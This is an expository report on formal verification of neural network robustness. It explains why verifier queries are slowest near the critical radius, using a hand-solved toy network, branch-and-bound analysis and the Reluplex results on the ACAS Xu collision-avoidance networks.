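# Why neural network robustness queries are hardest near the critical radius

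## What a robustness query asks and how solvers answer it

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that deals with mathematical proofs about programs. Its most studied property is local robustness, which requires a classifier that puts an input in the right class to keep it there when the input changes slightly. Many networks lack this property, so a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can move it into another class. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) collects 39 works that propose an algorithm or a tool for checking robustness. These tools are called verifiers or solvers, and since 2020 they have been compared in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP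 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen entrants and 3,618 problem instances for the latest edition.

Researchers often report that verifiers quickly settle robustness queries that allow very small or very large changes to the input, and that the slow queries lie near the critical radius, where the answer changes from safe to unsafe. Examining this pattern requires exact definitions of the query, the critical radius and how much work the solver does.

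### The query, the margin and the critical radius

A classifier takes a list of numbers $x$ (for a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 784 pixel brightnesses) and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Fix an input $x_0$ that the network correctly puts in class $c$, and a radius $\varepsilon$. The inputs under consideration are

$$B_\varepsilon(x_0) = \{x : \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

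This is a ball in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a change by its largest single component. Each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so the ball is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. A robustness query asks whether the network assigns class $c$ to every input in this cube.

The margin of an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, $m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \ne c} f_j(x)$. It is positive exactly when class $c$ wins. The query therefore comes down to one number, the smallest margin anywhere in the region:

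$$m^*(\varepsilon) = \min_{x \in B_\varepsilon(x_0)} m(x).$$

If $m^*(\varepsilon)$ is positive, the network is robust at that radius. Otherwise the region contains a counterexample, an input for which some wrong class ties with or beats the correct one. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, write the same condition as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They flip the sign and maximise the best wrong class's lead over the correct class, so the network is robust if and only if the maximum is below zero. The encoding is exact, and a general-purpose optimiser can in principle solve it.

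For two radii $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$ around the same input, the smaller region lies inside the larger one. A counterexample at $\varepsilon_1$ is therefore also a counterexample at $\varepsilon_2$, and a proof of safety at $\varepsilon_2$ also covers $\varepsilon_1$. The minimum margin $m^*$ never rises as the radius grows, because a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. The answer is thus monotone in $\varepsilon$, meaning that as the radius grows it can change from safe to unsafe but never back.

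The radius at which this happens is the critical radius $\varepsilon^*$. Every smaller radius is safe and every larger one contains a counterexample. At $\varepsilon^*$ itself the smallest margin is zero, and authors differ on whether to count this tie as safe. The critical radius depends on both the input and the network. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, use monotonicity to look for it by bisection. If a query at 0.003 comes back safe and one at 0.005 produces a counterexample, $\varepsilon^*$ must lie between the two.

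### Two answers and two kinds of evidence

The competition's file format describes a counterexample, which is an input inside the region for which the network predicts some other class. A solver answers "sat" (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists, which means the property is violated, and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) if none exists, which means the property is verified. If the solver reaches its time limit without either answer, the result is a timeout.

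A single input is enough to prove a "violated" answer, and checking it takes one run of the network. Under the 2026 rules, the organisers ignore any output values a tool reports and run the submitted input through a fixed reference program. The input must lie exactly inside the region. When tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must prove it. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150.

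No single input can prove a verified answer, because the claim covers infinitely many inputs. Testing many inputs can't prove it either. For a 784-pixel image, the cube has $2^{784}$ corners, roughly $10^{236}$, and the smallest margin need not lie at a corner. A proof has to reason about whole regions at once, and most of the machinery in a verifier exists to do this.

Rounding can make both answers unreliable. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that the branch-and-bound algorithm in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, wrongly declared 97 per cent of the test inputs robust on a network with a planted backdoor. The algorithm's arithmetic ignores rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary can also become invalid, or valid again, depending on the numerical details of how the network runs. The organisers therefore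 do not penalise a counterexample whose outputs fall short of a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, but they do not let it overturn another tool's "unsat" either. Queries near the critical radius are the most vulnerable to these problems because their smallest margin is close to zero.

### How a complete verifier works

A complete verifier always gives the right answer if it has unlimited time, memory and numerical precision. Modern ones try the faster methods first. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN as running an attack, then computing a bound, and then, if neither answers the query, splitting the problem into cases.

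An attack is a fast search for a counterexample. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts at a point in the region and computes how the margin changes with each input component. It moves every component a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, projects the result back into the region if it has left, and repeats. If the margin reaches zero, the attack has found a counterexample that answers the query. If it does not, the query remains open, because the search may have stopped at a local minimum when the margin is lower elsewhere in the region.

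To prove safety, the solver needs a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest margin, which it gets by simplifying the network. The networks considered here consist of linear layers, which are easy to reason about, separated by ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron takes a number $z$ and returns $y = \max(0, z)$. Suppose the solver has computed lower and upper bounds $l$ and $u$ on $z$ within the region. If $l > 0$, the neuron is always active and copies its input, and if $u \le 0$, it always returns zero, so it is linear in both cases. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and its graph over the interval has a kink.

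A relaxation replaces the kinked graph with a simpler shape that contains it. The standard choice is a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The upper edge is the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. For $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, this is $y = 0.75\,(z + 1)$, so at $z = 0$, where the neuron returns 0, the triangle allows any output up to 0.75. Its area, a common measure of the error, is $-lu/2 = 1.5$. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) credit the triangle to Ehlers (2017) and note that it is the tightest convex shape for a single neuron. The relaxed network allows every output the real one can produce, and more, so its smallest margin is never above the true one. A positive bound therefore proves robustness, while a negative one leaves the question open.

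The looseness comes from treating neurons separately. Suppose two neurons receive the same input $z$ between −1 and 3, and the margin is $0.5 + y_1 - y_2$. Both neurons compute the same value, so the true margin is 0.5 everywhere. But the relaxation allows $y_1 = 0$ and $y_2 = 0.75$ at $z = 0$, which gives a bound of −0.25. The query is safe, but the solver cannot conclude this from the bound. If the margin were $1 + y_1 - y_2$, the same error of 0.75 would leave a bound of 0.25, and the solver could stop.

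Large verifiers do not solve for the triangles directly. They keep one line above each unstable neuron and one below, the lower of the form $y \ge \alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that the solver can tune, and push these lines through the layers until the margin has a linear lower bound $a \cdot x + b$ in terms of the input. Over the cube, the minimum of that expression is

$$a \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

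Computing it takes a single pass, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once. A larger radius hurts directly, through the last term of the formula, and indirectly, by widening each neuron's interval $[l, u]$, which makes more neurons unstable and their triangles bigger.

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that layer-by-layer relaxations of this kind can give, on image classifiers trained in several ways. The smallest radius at which projected gradient descent found a counterexample was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius that the relaxation could prove safe. At radii between these two, neither the attack nor the relaxation settles the query.

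Solvers use branch and bound on queries that a single bound leaves undecided. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The solver keeps a queue of subproblems, which initially holds only the original query. It removes one subproblem and computes a bound for it. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is finished. Otherwise, the solver picks an unstable neuron and adds two subproblems to the queue, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The neuron is linear in each, so its triangle disappears. When the queue is empty, the original query is verified, because the finished subproblems together cover the whole region. In the example with two neurons, one split is enough. Both neurons return 0 for $z < 0$ and $z$ for $z \ge 0$, and each half has a bound of exactly 0.5.

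Splitting a neuron can improve the bound much more in one case than in the other. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with two inputs and four hidden neurons. The first bound is −0.1663, and a more careful calculation raises it to −0.0942 and shows that one of the four neurons is always active. The solver then splits another neuron. The inactive case gets a bound of 0.0001, just enough to close it, but the active case gets −0.0941, barely better than before, and needs further splitting.

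Usually, though, splitting a case improves the bound or leaves it unchanged. Ren and colleagues recorded the trees of cases that α,β-CROWN builds on five image classifiers. The bound did not fall in 96.6 to 99.9 per cent of the steps from a case to one of its subcases. The trees had 163 to 2,535 nodes, depending on the network.

If the solver keeps splitting until no unstable neuron is left, the network is linear on every piece and the bound can be exact, so the method is complete. But $n$ unstable neurons allow up to $2^n$ combinations of states. To return "verified", the solver must close every case it has opened. It can return "violated" as soon as it finds a counterexample, so some solvers, such as the one in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), search for one again inside the splitting loop. Solvers can also learn from the cases they have closed. *Learning Lookahead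 Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes "cuts", which are combinations of neuron states that the solver has shown to be impossible and can skip when they recur.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-hard for ReLU networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the critical radius to within a factor of about the logarithm of the number of neurons, when the size of a change is measured by the sum of the absolute values of its components. These results concern the worst case over all networks and inputs, so they do not show which queries will be slow in practice.

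### The claim and what would test it

In their work on warmstarting, which reuses a solver's effort on one query for the next, Bosman and colleagues write that running time "tends to become prohibitively expensive near the decision boundary". In other words, queries take longest when their radius is close to $\varepsilon^*$. This fits the mechanism described so far, because a relaxation with a modest error can prove a large margin but not a tiny one, and attacks succeed more easily when there are many counterexamples.

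Much of the evidence is less direct. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes a system that tries a fast verifier first and passes the inputs it cannot certify to slower ones. Its average running time rises at intermediate radii such as 0.15 and falls again at 0.25, where many inputs are clearly not robust and the system rejects them early. This pattern is expected if queries are hardest near the critical radius, but the average combines images with different critical radii. A radius of 0.15 is far below $\varepsilon^*$ for some images and far above it for others, so the average cannot show which images took the most time.

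A proper test needs three measurements for each query: the running time, the answer, and the radius divided by that input's own $\varepsilon^*$. If the solver times out, the recorded time is only a lower limit. The answer matters because queries at 95 and 105 per cent of $\varepsilon^*$ are equally close to the critical radius, but the first requires a proof that no counterexample exists and the second requires only a single counterexample. The radius must be relative because a radius of 0.1 may be below the critical value for one image and five times the critical value for another.

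The last of these is the hard one to get, because pinning down $\varepsilon^*$ means settling queries on both sides of it, and if the claim is right, those queries are the most likely to time out. Dropping the unsolved cases discards data from the region being studied, but an experimenter who keeps them often has to measure against an interval for $\varepsilon^*$ rather than an exact value.

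## A small network solved by hand at every radius

The critical radius can be hard to pin down, but for a network simple enough to solve with algebra, a formula gives both that radius and the number of cases a solver has to close at each smaller radius. The network in this section was invented for this report, but it is built from the same pair of neurons that *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, by Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, uses to explain its verifier.

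### The network and its critical radius

The network has 40 inputs, arranged in 20 pairs $(a_i, b_i)$, and the original input $x_0$ sets all of them to 0. Each pair feeds two ReLU neurons. One receives $a_i + b_i$ and the other receives $a_i - b_i$. The margin is 1 minus the average over the pairs of what the two neurons return:

$$m(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i + b_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i - b_i)\Big].$$

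At the original input every neuron returns 0 and the margin is 1. Within radius $\varepsilon$, each $a$ and each $b$ can lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. What a pair contributes to the average depends on which of its neurons are active:

| Neuron on $a+b$ | Neuron on $a-b$ | Sum of the two outputs | Largest value in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $2a$ | $2\varepsilon$ |
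| active | inactive | $a+b$ | $2\varepsilon$ |
| inactive | active | $a-b$ | $2\varepsilon$ |
| inactive | inactive | $0$ | $0$ |

No pair can contribute more than $2\varepsilon$. The pairs share no inputs, so all 20 can reach $2\varepsilon$ at once, and the smallest margin in the region is

$$m^*(\varepsilon) = 1 - 2\varepsilon.$$

This is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so $\varepsilon^* = 0.5$. At radius 0.51, the input with every $a = 0.51$ and every $b = 0$ is a counterexample with margin $-0.02$.

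All 40 neurons are unstable at every radius, because $a+b$ and $a-b$ both range from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$. In a trained network the number of unstable neurons usually grows with the radius, which is an obvious possible explanation for the rise in running time. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give the large share of stable neurons as one reason why their solver could handle networks with more than 100,000 neurons. Here, 40 neurons are unstable at a radius of 0.01 and at a radius of 0.49, and at either radius all $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion) combinations of their states occur somewhere in the region. The number of unstable neurons therefore cannot explain why one radius is harder than another in this network.

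### Below the critical radius, the cases multiply

Suppose that a solver uses the triangle relaxation and splits on neurons. With $l = -2\varepsilon$ and $u = 2\varepsilon$, the upper edge of each triangle is $y \le z/2 + \varepsilon$. Adding the two edges for one pair gives

$$y_1 + y_2 \;\le\; \frac{a+b}{2} + \varepsilon + \frac{a-b}{2} + \varepsilon \;=\; a + 2\varepsilon \;\le\; 3\varepsilon.$$

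The true maximum is $2\varepsilon$, so the relaxation overestimates each pair by $\varepsilon$, and the solver's first bound on the margin is $1 - 3\varepsilon$. This bound is positive for every radius below 1/3, so the solver finishes after a single calculation at those radii. The critical radius is 1/2, which is 1.5 times as large. Salman and colleagues measured gaps of 1.5 to 5 times on image classifiers, so the gap in this invented network is at the low end of that range.

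At radii of 1/3 and above, the first bound is zero or negative even though the query is safe. The relaxation's margin is lowest at points where every $a = \varepsilon$, and there it allows a pair to contribute $3\varepsilon$. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such points "spurious counterexamples", and they force the solver to start splitting.

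Consider what splitting does to one pair. The solver first splits the neuron on $a+b$:

- If that neuron is inactive, it returns 0. The other neuron still has its triangle, which allows at most $(a-b)/2 + \varepsilon \le 2\varepsilon$. This is the true maximum, and the pair needs no more work.
- If that neuron is active, it returns $a+b$, and the total can still reach $\tfrac{3}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b + \varepsilon = 3\varepsilon$ at $a = b = \varepsilon$. The bound has not improved at all. The solver has to split the neuron on $a-b$ as well, and both of the resulting cases then have a maximum of $2\varepsilon$.

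Removing the error from one pair therefore takes three cases. Starting with the neuron on $a-b$ gives the same result by symmetry.

Solvers often recompute the bounds on the other neurons after a split. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes this step as a way to limit the growth of the search tree. Recomputing the bounds does not help here, because even with $a+b \ge 0$ imposed, $a-b$ can still take any value from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$.

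Suppose the solver has fully split $s$ of the 20 pairs. Those pairs contribute at most $2\varepsilon$ each and the others at most $3\varepsilon$, so the bound is

$$1 - \frac{2\varepsilon s + 3\varepsilon(20 - s)}{20} \;=\; 1 - 3\varepsilon + \frac{s\,\varepsilon}{20}.$$

It is positive when $s$ exceeds $20(3 - 1/\varepsilon)$. On every branch, the solver has to split pairs until $s$ reaches the smallest such whole number. Each split triples the number of cases, so the proof consists of $3^s$ closed cases for that value of $s$. Changing the order of the splits cannot reduce this number, since splitting any pair gives the same three cases and the same gain.

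| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Smallest margin | First bound | Pairs to split, $s$ | Cases to close, $3^s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 3 | 27 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 11 | 177,147 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.35 | 16 | 43,046,721 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | −0.47 | 20 | 3,486,784,401 |

A binary tree with $N$ closed cases at its ends has $2N - 1$ nodes, and each node needs a bound. A solver that computed a million bounds per second would need about a third of a second at a radius of 0.40, a minute and a half at 0.45, and nearly two hours at 0.49. The last query would exceed a one-hour time limit. The time stops growing at about 0.488, where the solver has to split all 20 pairs.

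Ren and colleagues describe this kind of proof as a boundary drawn across the tree. Every path down from the original query has a depth at which the bound stops being negative, and the proof is complete once the solver has reached that depth on all of them. In the example at $\varepsilon = 0.40$, a path that meets only inactive first neurons reaches the boundary after 11 splits, and one that meets only active first neurons reaches it after 22. A larger radius moves the boundary deeper, and the number of paths that cross it grows exponentially with the depth.

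The formula for $s$ is easier to interpret with the margin in it. Since the first bound is too low by $\varepsilon$ and the true margin is $m^*$, the condition $s > 20(3 - 1/\varepsilon)$ is the same as

$$\frac{s}{20} \;>\; 1 - \frac{m^*}{\varepsilon}.$$

The share of pairs that the solver has to split is one minus the ratio of the margin to the error of the relaxation. If the margin is larger than the error, no pairs need splitting. As the margin shrinks to zero, the share rises to one. A larger radius both lowers the margin and increases the error.

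Changing the constant 1 in the margin while keeping the radius at 0.40 shows the effect of the margin alone, because the error stays at 0.40 and the neurons and their triangles do not change. The number of cases is $3^6 = 729$ for a smallest margin of 0.30, 177,147 for the original 0.20, and about 43 million for 0.10. Each reduction of 0.02 in the margin triples the number of cases.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort on trained networks in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019). They varied one parameter of a verification problem at a time, including the margin by which the property is true or false. The margin took twelve values from −10,000 to 10,000. For almost every solver they tried, properties with a large margin in either direction were easy and those with a small margin were "significantly harder". They advise caution in generalising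 because the data set has only 27 networks.

Adding pairs makes this network much harder to verify above a radius of 1/3, but no harder below it. With 40 pairs instead of 20, the first bound would still be $1 - 3\varepsilon$ and the critical radius would still be 0.5, but the proof at 0.45 would need $3^{32}$ cases, or about 1.9 quadrillion.

All pairs in the example matter equally, so ranking them cannot help. In a trained network, some neurons affect the margin much more than others. Bunel and colleagues score each unstable neuron by how much they expect splitting it to improve the bound, and split the highest-scoring one first. With a good ranking, a verifier can prove a query with far fewer splits, and the amount of computation need not grow as smoothly as in the table.

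### Above the critical radius, one input is enough

At any radius above 0.5 no proof of safety exists, and the solver only needs one counterexample. Suppose it looks for one with projected gradient descent from a random starting point. For each pair, the first step depends on which neurons are active at the start:

- With both active, lowering the margin means raising $a$, and the pair ends at $a = \varepsilon$ with the full contribution of $2\varepsilon$.
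- With only the neuron on $a+b$ active, $a$ and $b$ both rise, and the pair ends at $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, again contributing $2\varepsilon$.
- With only the neuron on $a-b$ active, $a$ rises and $b$ falls, and the pair ends at $(\varepsilon, -\varepsilon)$ with the same contribution.
- With both inactive, a small change to $a$ or $b$ changes nothing. The gradient is zero, so the pair never moves and contributes 0.

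The lines $a+b = 0$ and $a-b = 0$ cut the square of possible starting values into four equal triangles, so each pair gets stuck with probability 1/4 at every radius. If $j$ pairs are stuck, the attack ends at a margin of $1 - \varepsilon(20-j)/10$. Just above the critical radius, a single stuck pair makes the attack fail. At a larger radius, the attack can succeed even with several pairs stuck, and the binomial distribution gives its chance of success.

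| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Smallest margin | Stuck pairs the attack can afford | Chance of success per start | Average number of starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.3% | 315 |
| 0.55 | −0.10 | 1 | 2.4% | 41 |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 3 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 0.70 | −0.40 | 5 | 62% | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | −0.60 | 7 | 90% | 1.1 |

Violated queries also become harder as the radius approaches 0.5 and the margin shrinks, but attacks need far less computation than proofs. If the attack takes 100 gradient steps per start and each step requires as much computation as one bound, it needs about 31,500 steps on average at radius 0.51. The proof at 0.49 needs about seven billion bounds, over 200,000 times as many.

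The proof at 0.49 has 3.5 billion closed cases, while the counterexample at 0.51 is 40 numbers, even though both radii are equally far from $\varepsilon^*$.

*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver, ABONN, that first visits the subproblems it considers most likely to contain a counterexample. A good order can end the search early only if the property is violated. In the invented network at radii above 0.5, all of the $3^{20}$ fully split cases contain a counterexample, so a depth-first solver reaches one after at most 40 splits.

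A solver with a limited attack can still be slow just above $\varepsilon^*$. With 30 random starts, the attack succeeds about 9 per cent of the time at a radius of 0.51, 52 per cent at 0.55 and over 99.9 per cent at 0.60. When it fails, the solver moves on to bounding and splitting, even though no proof of robustness exists. Attacks also miss counterexamples on trained networks. On classifiers for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, Tjeng and colleagues' complete solver found more counterexamples than a strong gradient attack did.

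A solver that attacks first and then splits has little work to do up to radius 1/3. Beyond that, the number of cases it must check rises exponentially, reaching several billion just below 0.5. Just above 0.5 the number depends on luck, and by 0.6 it is almost always small again.

### Deciding the query and computing the margin

Answering a robustness query only requires determining whether the smallest margin is positive. Finding the margin's value does not get easier at the radii where answering the query does.

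Bunel and colleagues first present branch and bound as a method for finding the minimum margin. The solver keeps the lowest margin it has found at any actual input, which is an upper limit on the true minimum, and discards any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds that limit. It stops when the upper limit and the lowest remaining bound agree to within a small tolerance. Finding the exact minimum "is not necessary for verification", they write, so to answer a query they change one line and start the upper limit at zero. The result is the early-stopping search that verifiers use.

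In the example, this small change accounts for the whole peak. Suppose the solver wants the exact minimum and has already found an input that attains it, with a margin of $1 - 2\varepsilon$. A subproblem with $s$ fully split pairs has a bound of

$$1 - 2\varepsilon - \varepsilon\,\frac{20 - s}{20},$$

which is below $1 - 2\varepsilon$ until $s$ reaches 20. The solver can't discard anything before it has split all the pairs, so it needs $3^{20}$ cases, about 3.5 billion, at every radius. It needs them at 0.01, where one bound settles the query, and at 0.70, where the attack succeeds in more than half of its starts. A graph of its cost against the radius would be a horizontal line.

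Allowing an error of 0.01 in the margin changes this slightly. At a radius of 0.08, the solver can then leave two pairs unsplit and finish with 387 million cases. The error of the relaxation grows with the radius, so the same tolerance does not reduce the number of cases from a radius of about 0.2 upwards. The number of cases rises at first and then stays flat, including at 0.5.

The query is cheaper because it allows the solver to stop early, and it can stop earliest when the margin is far from zero. For safe radii in the example, the saving has a simple form. If $N = 3^{20}$ is the number of cases needed for the exact minimum, deciding the query takes about

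$$N^{\,1 - m^*/\varepsilon}$$

cases, apart from rounding to a whole number of pairs. At $m^* = 0$ the two costs are equal.

Researchers in combinatorial search had already studied this relation in other problems. *Search and Phase Transitions*, by Slaney, Thiébaux and Walsh, collects the abstracts of several such papers. In a 1998 paper, Slaney and Thiébaux express the difficulty of deciding whether a solution within a given cost exists in terms of the difficulty of finding an optimal solution and the distance between the given cost and the optimum. They tested the expression on a planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. A 2000 paper adds that deciding is typically much easier than optimising if the threshold is not too close to the optimum. In the travelling salesman problem, optimising means finding the shortest tour, and deciding means determining whether some tour is shorter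 than a given length. In a robustness query, the threshold is a margin of zero, and the radius determines how far the optimum lies from it.

### Changing the solver changes the peak

The analysis so far assumes the triangle relaxation, splits on single neurons, and an attack with random starts. These choices affect how much computation each radius takes, but they don't change the network's critical radius.

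Above the critical radius $\varepsilon^* = 0.5$, the invented network is easy for a solver that evaluates it at the solution of the relaxed problem. The triangle relaxation of a pair reaches its highest value, $a + 2\varepsilon$, when $a = \varepsilon$, whatever $b$ is, so every point that minimizes the relaxed margin has $a = \varepsilon$ in every pair. At any such point the real network's margin is exactly $1 - 2\varepsilon$, the true minimum. This is negative at every radius above 0.5, so the solver finds a counterexample with no attack and no splitting. Some of Bunel and colleagues' solvers include this test.

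It does not help on the safe side. At radius 0.49 the same test finds an input with a margin of 0.02, the smallest in the region, but the solver still has to show that no other input has a smaller margin, which takes the same 3.5 billion cases as before.

The attack can also improve without a relaxation. If it redraws starting values only for the stuck pairs, the chance that all 20 pairs are free is 73 per cent after three draws and 98 per cent after five. At radius 0.51, the original attack needs 315 full starts on average.

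To remove the difficulty below 0.5, the solver needs a better relaxation. The triangles treat the two neurons of a pair separately and so allow both to be too high at the same time. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes multi-neuron relaxations, which instead find the tightest convex shape around the joint behaviour of several neurons in a layer. For one pair of the example, this shape includes the constraint

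$$y_1 + y_2 \;\le\; a + \varepsilon.$$

The constraint is valid because each of the four possible sums, $2a$, $a+b$, $a-b$ and $0$, is at most $a + \varepsilon$ within the region. The maximum of $a + \varepsilon$ is $2\varepsilon$, so the first bound on the margin becomes $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which is exact. A single calculation therefore proves every query with a radius below 0.5. If the solver also tests the point where its relaxation is lowest, it answers every query at the first step, so the peak disappears.

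Singh and colleagues derive the same constraint for a radius of 1. In their example, the two neurons feed another layer, and the aim is to prove that an output never exceeds 4. The triangles give an upper bound of 5 at best, while the joint constraint gives 4, which proves the property. They also tested a handwritten-digit network with nine layers of 200 neurons. At a radius of 0.015, they computed a box guaranteed to contain all of the network's outputs. Its volume was about $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ with neurons treated singly, $5.1 \times 10^{7}$ in groups of two, and $3.0 \times 10^{5}$ in groups of three.

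Joint relaxations take more computation because, for a group of $k$ neurons, the method combines $2^k$ shapes, one for each combination of states, and the work for each can itself grow exponentially with $k$. The solver also has to choose the right groups. Singh and colleagues group the neurons with the largest triangles, but in the invented network all 40 triangles have the same area, $2\varepsilon^2$, so area can't be used to choose between them. Only 20 of the 780 possible pairs share inputs. Neurons that don't share inputs vary independently, so treating two of them jointly gives exactly the two triangles again. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) notes that the method of Singh and colleagues reduces to the triangle relaxation in some cases.

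A relaxation can also be tighter than the triangles without being exact. Suppose a joint method overestimated each pair by $0.1\varepsilon$, where the triangles overestimate it by $\varepsilon$. It would then prove every radius up to about 0.476 without splitting, compared with 1/3 for the triangles, and at 0.49 the proof would need 12 split pairs and 531,441 cases. But the number of pairs to split still depends on the ratio of the margin to the error, and the margin goes to zero at $\varepsilon^*$. From about 0.499 up to $\varepsilon^*$, the solver would again need all $3^{20}$ cases, so the better relaxation makes the peak much narrower but no lower.

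A relaxation can also become worse, for example if the limits $l$ and $u$ of each neuron are computed over all valid inputs instead of only over the region of the query. If the inputs of the example could range from −1 to 1, each neuron would get limits of −2 and 2, and at a radius of 0.30 the first bound would drop from 0.10 to −1.30. The query, which took one calculation before, would then need a large search.

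Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on a trained classifier for handwritten digits, keeping the queries and the radius of 0.1 fixed. Their solver explored an average of 1.91 cases per query with the limits for the region and 649.63 with the limits for the whole input range. The mean solving time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds.

General-purpose optimisers represent each unstable neuron with a variable that must be 0 or 1, but first let it take any value in between. Both Tjeng and colleagues and Bunel and colleagues point out that this gives the triangle relaxation, so on the invented network such an optimiser would also start from a bound of $1 - 3\varepsilon$. Any advantage would have to come from the constraints it adds automatically.

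The peak in the example thus depends on both the query and the solver. When Bunel and colleagues varied the margin and the size of their trained networks, however, nearly all of the solvers slowed down on the same problems, and they took this as a sign that hard properties are "intrinsically hard". Their observation also fits the example, because most of the solvers they compared used the triangle relaxation or a looser one, and solvers that make the same error should slow down at the same margins.

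In the same paper, Bunel and colleagues compared solvers on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, with radii from 0.11 to 0.14. A branch-and-bound solver using their neuron scores was much faster than a general-purpose optimiser on the easy queries, but the gap closed as the queries became harder, and the optimiser was slightly ahead on the hardest ones. They suspect that the scores stop being a good guide after many splits.

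## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks and the first exact radii

No simple formula gives the number of cases a solver must close for a trained network, so experimenters have to time the solver at several radii. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this early on in *Reluplex*, for five inputs to a network that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft.

### The networks and the solver

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises either that the aircraft is clear of conflict or that it should make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and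 two speeds) and has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. It scores the five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score, so the margin is the lowest of the other four scores minus the score of the correct advice.

The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats the value a neuron receives and the value it returns as two separate variables, and temporarily lets them violate the neuron's input-output rule. It starts from an assignment that breaks some constraints and repairs them one at a time, either by moving a variable back inside its limits or by changing one of a neuron's two values to match the other. A repair often breaks another constraint. Once a neuron has needed five repairs, the solver splits it into its active and inactive cases. The solver also tightens the limits on the variables as it runs,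 which can determine a neuron's state without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 per cent of the neurons was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

The solver returns "violated" when no broken constraint is left and "verified" when every case has ended in a contradiction. It has no separate attack, so it can find a counterexample only by repairing constraints.

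### Five inputs at five radii

Katz and colleagues chose five arbitrary inputs to one of the 45 networks and ran Reluplex on each at five radii. The times are in seconds.

| Input | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verified, 57 | verified, 609 | violated, 24 | violated, 239 | violated, 135 |
| 2 | verified, 5 | verified, 57 | verified, 285 | verified, 1,167 | verified, 5,880 |
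| 3 | verified, 1 | verified, 53 | verified, 99 | verified, 436 | verified, 863 |
| 4 | verified, 7 | verified, 656 | violated, 1,168 | violated, 977 | violated, 2 |
| 5 | verified, 6 | verified, 221 | verified, 1,331 | verified, 4,344 | verified, 14,560 |

All 25 queries finished, taking a little over nine hours in total. Inputs 1 and 4 are safe at 0.025 and have counterexamples at 0.05, so their critical radii lie between these values.

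Input 4 comes closest to showing the expected peak. Its query time rises from 7 seconds at radius 0.01 to 656 just below the radius where the answer changes and 1,168 just above it, then falls to 2 seconds at 0.1. The query at 0.075 does not fit this pattern, because it took 977 seconds even though its radius is at least 1.5 times $\varepsilon^*$. In the invented network, the attack already succeeds from most of its starts at 1.4 times the critical radius.

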